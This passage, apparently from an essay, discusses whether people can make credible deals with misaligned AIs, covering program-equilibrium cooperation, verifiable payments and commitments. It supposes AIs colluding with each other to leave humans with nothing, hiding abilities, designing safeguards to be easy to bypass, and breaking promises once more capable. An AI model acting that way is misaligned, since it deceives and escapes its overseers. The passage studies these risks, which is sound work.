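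Soares also argues that people able to make such a deal wouldn't need it. To know that an AI will keep a complicated promise, they would have to understand the AI so well that they could probably build a friendly one instead. This argument is persuasive for a promise to share the universe, since people must also be able to explain to the AI exactly what humanity wants. It is less persuasive for a simple exchange in which the AI hands over something that people can check.

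### Deals between AIs

If people can't read a superintelligence's intentions, it might prefer to deal with other AIs. A third commenter gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and has to promise people half the universe before they will release it. It knows that if it refuses, they will soon release a second AI, which wants staples. It could refuse on the understanding that the second AI will make three quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. Both AIs would do better than if the first had accepted the offer, and people would get nothing.

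Redwood Research thinks that early AIs would struggle to make such deals with their successors. The successor doesn't exist yet, so the early AI can't negotiate with it and would have to guess what it will do, whereas people can make the early AI an offer now. Redwood compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city in the hope that the attackers will reward them, which attackers have not always done.

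AIs that exist at the same time could read each other's code. The simplest program that does this, described earlier, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more flexible one called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is in different programming languages.

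*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes another program, which cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The 1% prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. The program always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates, and cooperates 1% of the time with one that defects, so J is 0.99. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a J above 1/3 would be enough (own calculation).

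These programs don't require functional or evidential decision theory, because reading the code causes the opponent to cooperate. So if AIs can cooperate more easily with each other than with people, that may simply be because AIs are easier to inspect. People could gain some of this advantage by having a program act for them, such as one that releases a payment when the AI has done its part.

Readable code also doesn't guarantee that 20 superintelligences would form an alliance. They might all prefer a deal to a fight but disagree about how to divide the gains. If two of them each commit to demanding 60% before reading the other's code, they will learn from reading it afterwards only that they are heading for a conflict.

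### What can replace prediction

People don't need to predict what an AI will do if it delivers first and they can check what they receive. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* divides what people might buy from an AI into three kinds. The first is evidence of misalignment, such as a demonstration that the AI had been hiding some of its abilities, which people can usually check at once. The second is safety research, which is harder to check because it might take years to discover that the AI had done it badly on purpose. The third is a promise not to take over, which is even harder to check. Evidence is therefore the most promising thing to buy, according to the essay.

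*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it later if they can verify that it complied and would spend the reward acceptably. Redwood Research would postpone some of this checking until people have better tools for examining what the AI intended. The delayed payment gives the AI a reason to want people to remain in control, since otherwise nobody will be there to pay it.

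*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* also favours compensating AIs that help, and suggests explaining their situation to them and offering alternatives to working for people. But Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks what an AI wants. An AI may pursue different goals in different conversations, or agree to a deal in one and know nothing about it in the next. Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the deal so that it remembers. If the AI only has to hand over some evidence, a single conversation may be enough.

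People and AI can cooperate without predicting each other if both expect to deal with each other again. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, players who stop cooperating forever after any defection can sustain cooperation if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one (own calculation). An AI that expects to be replaced within months may not care about later rounds, but the company will want to make deals with the AI's successors, which may learn from their training data whether the company paid. Redwood Research therefore recommends making small deals with immediate payment now to build a record.

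Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that repetition can be a fragile solution. In simulations of people who hear about each other's conduct through a social network, a gradual change in conditions could make everyone suddenly stop cooperating. Some games, such as a nuclear war, also happen only once. For these, they suggest a form of disarmament in which the two sides take turns giving up dangerous options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking its next step.

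A company could pay for research in a similar way. Suppose it buys ten pieces of work from an AI, paying $1 million after receiving each one. It has nothing to lose by refusing the last payment, so the AI won't deliver the last piece. The company then has no reason to make the ninth payment either, and so on back to the first. A deposit of slightly more than $1 million, which the company forfeits if it misses any payment, would prevent this. Without instalments, the deposit would have to cover the full $10 million (own example). But instalments wouldn't work for a confession, because the AI reveals that it is misaligned as soon as it begins.

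A deposit can bind the company because a court or a trustee can take the money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nothing comparable could bind a superintelligence, since nobody could punish it, and if it had helped design the safeguards, it could have made them easy to bypass. They accept that weaker AIs may keep their promises, but they doubt that an AI would still feel bound by those promises after becoming more capable, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at four.
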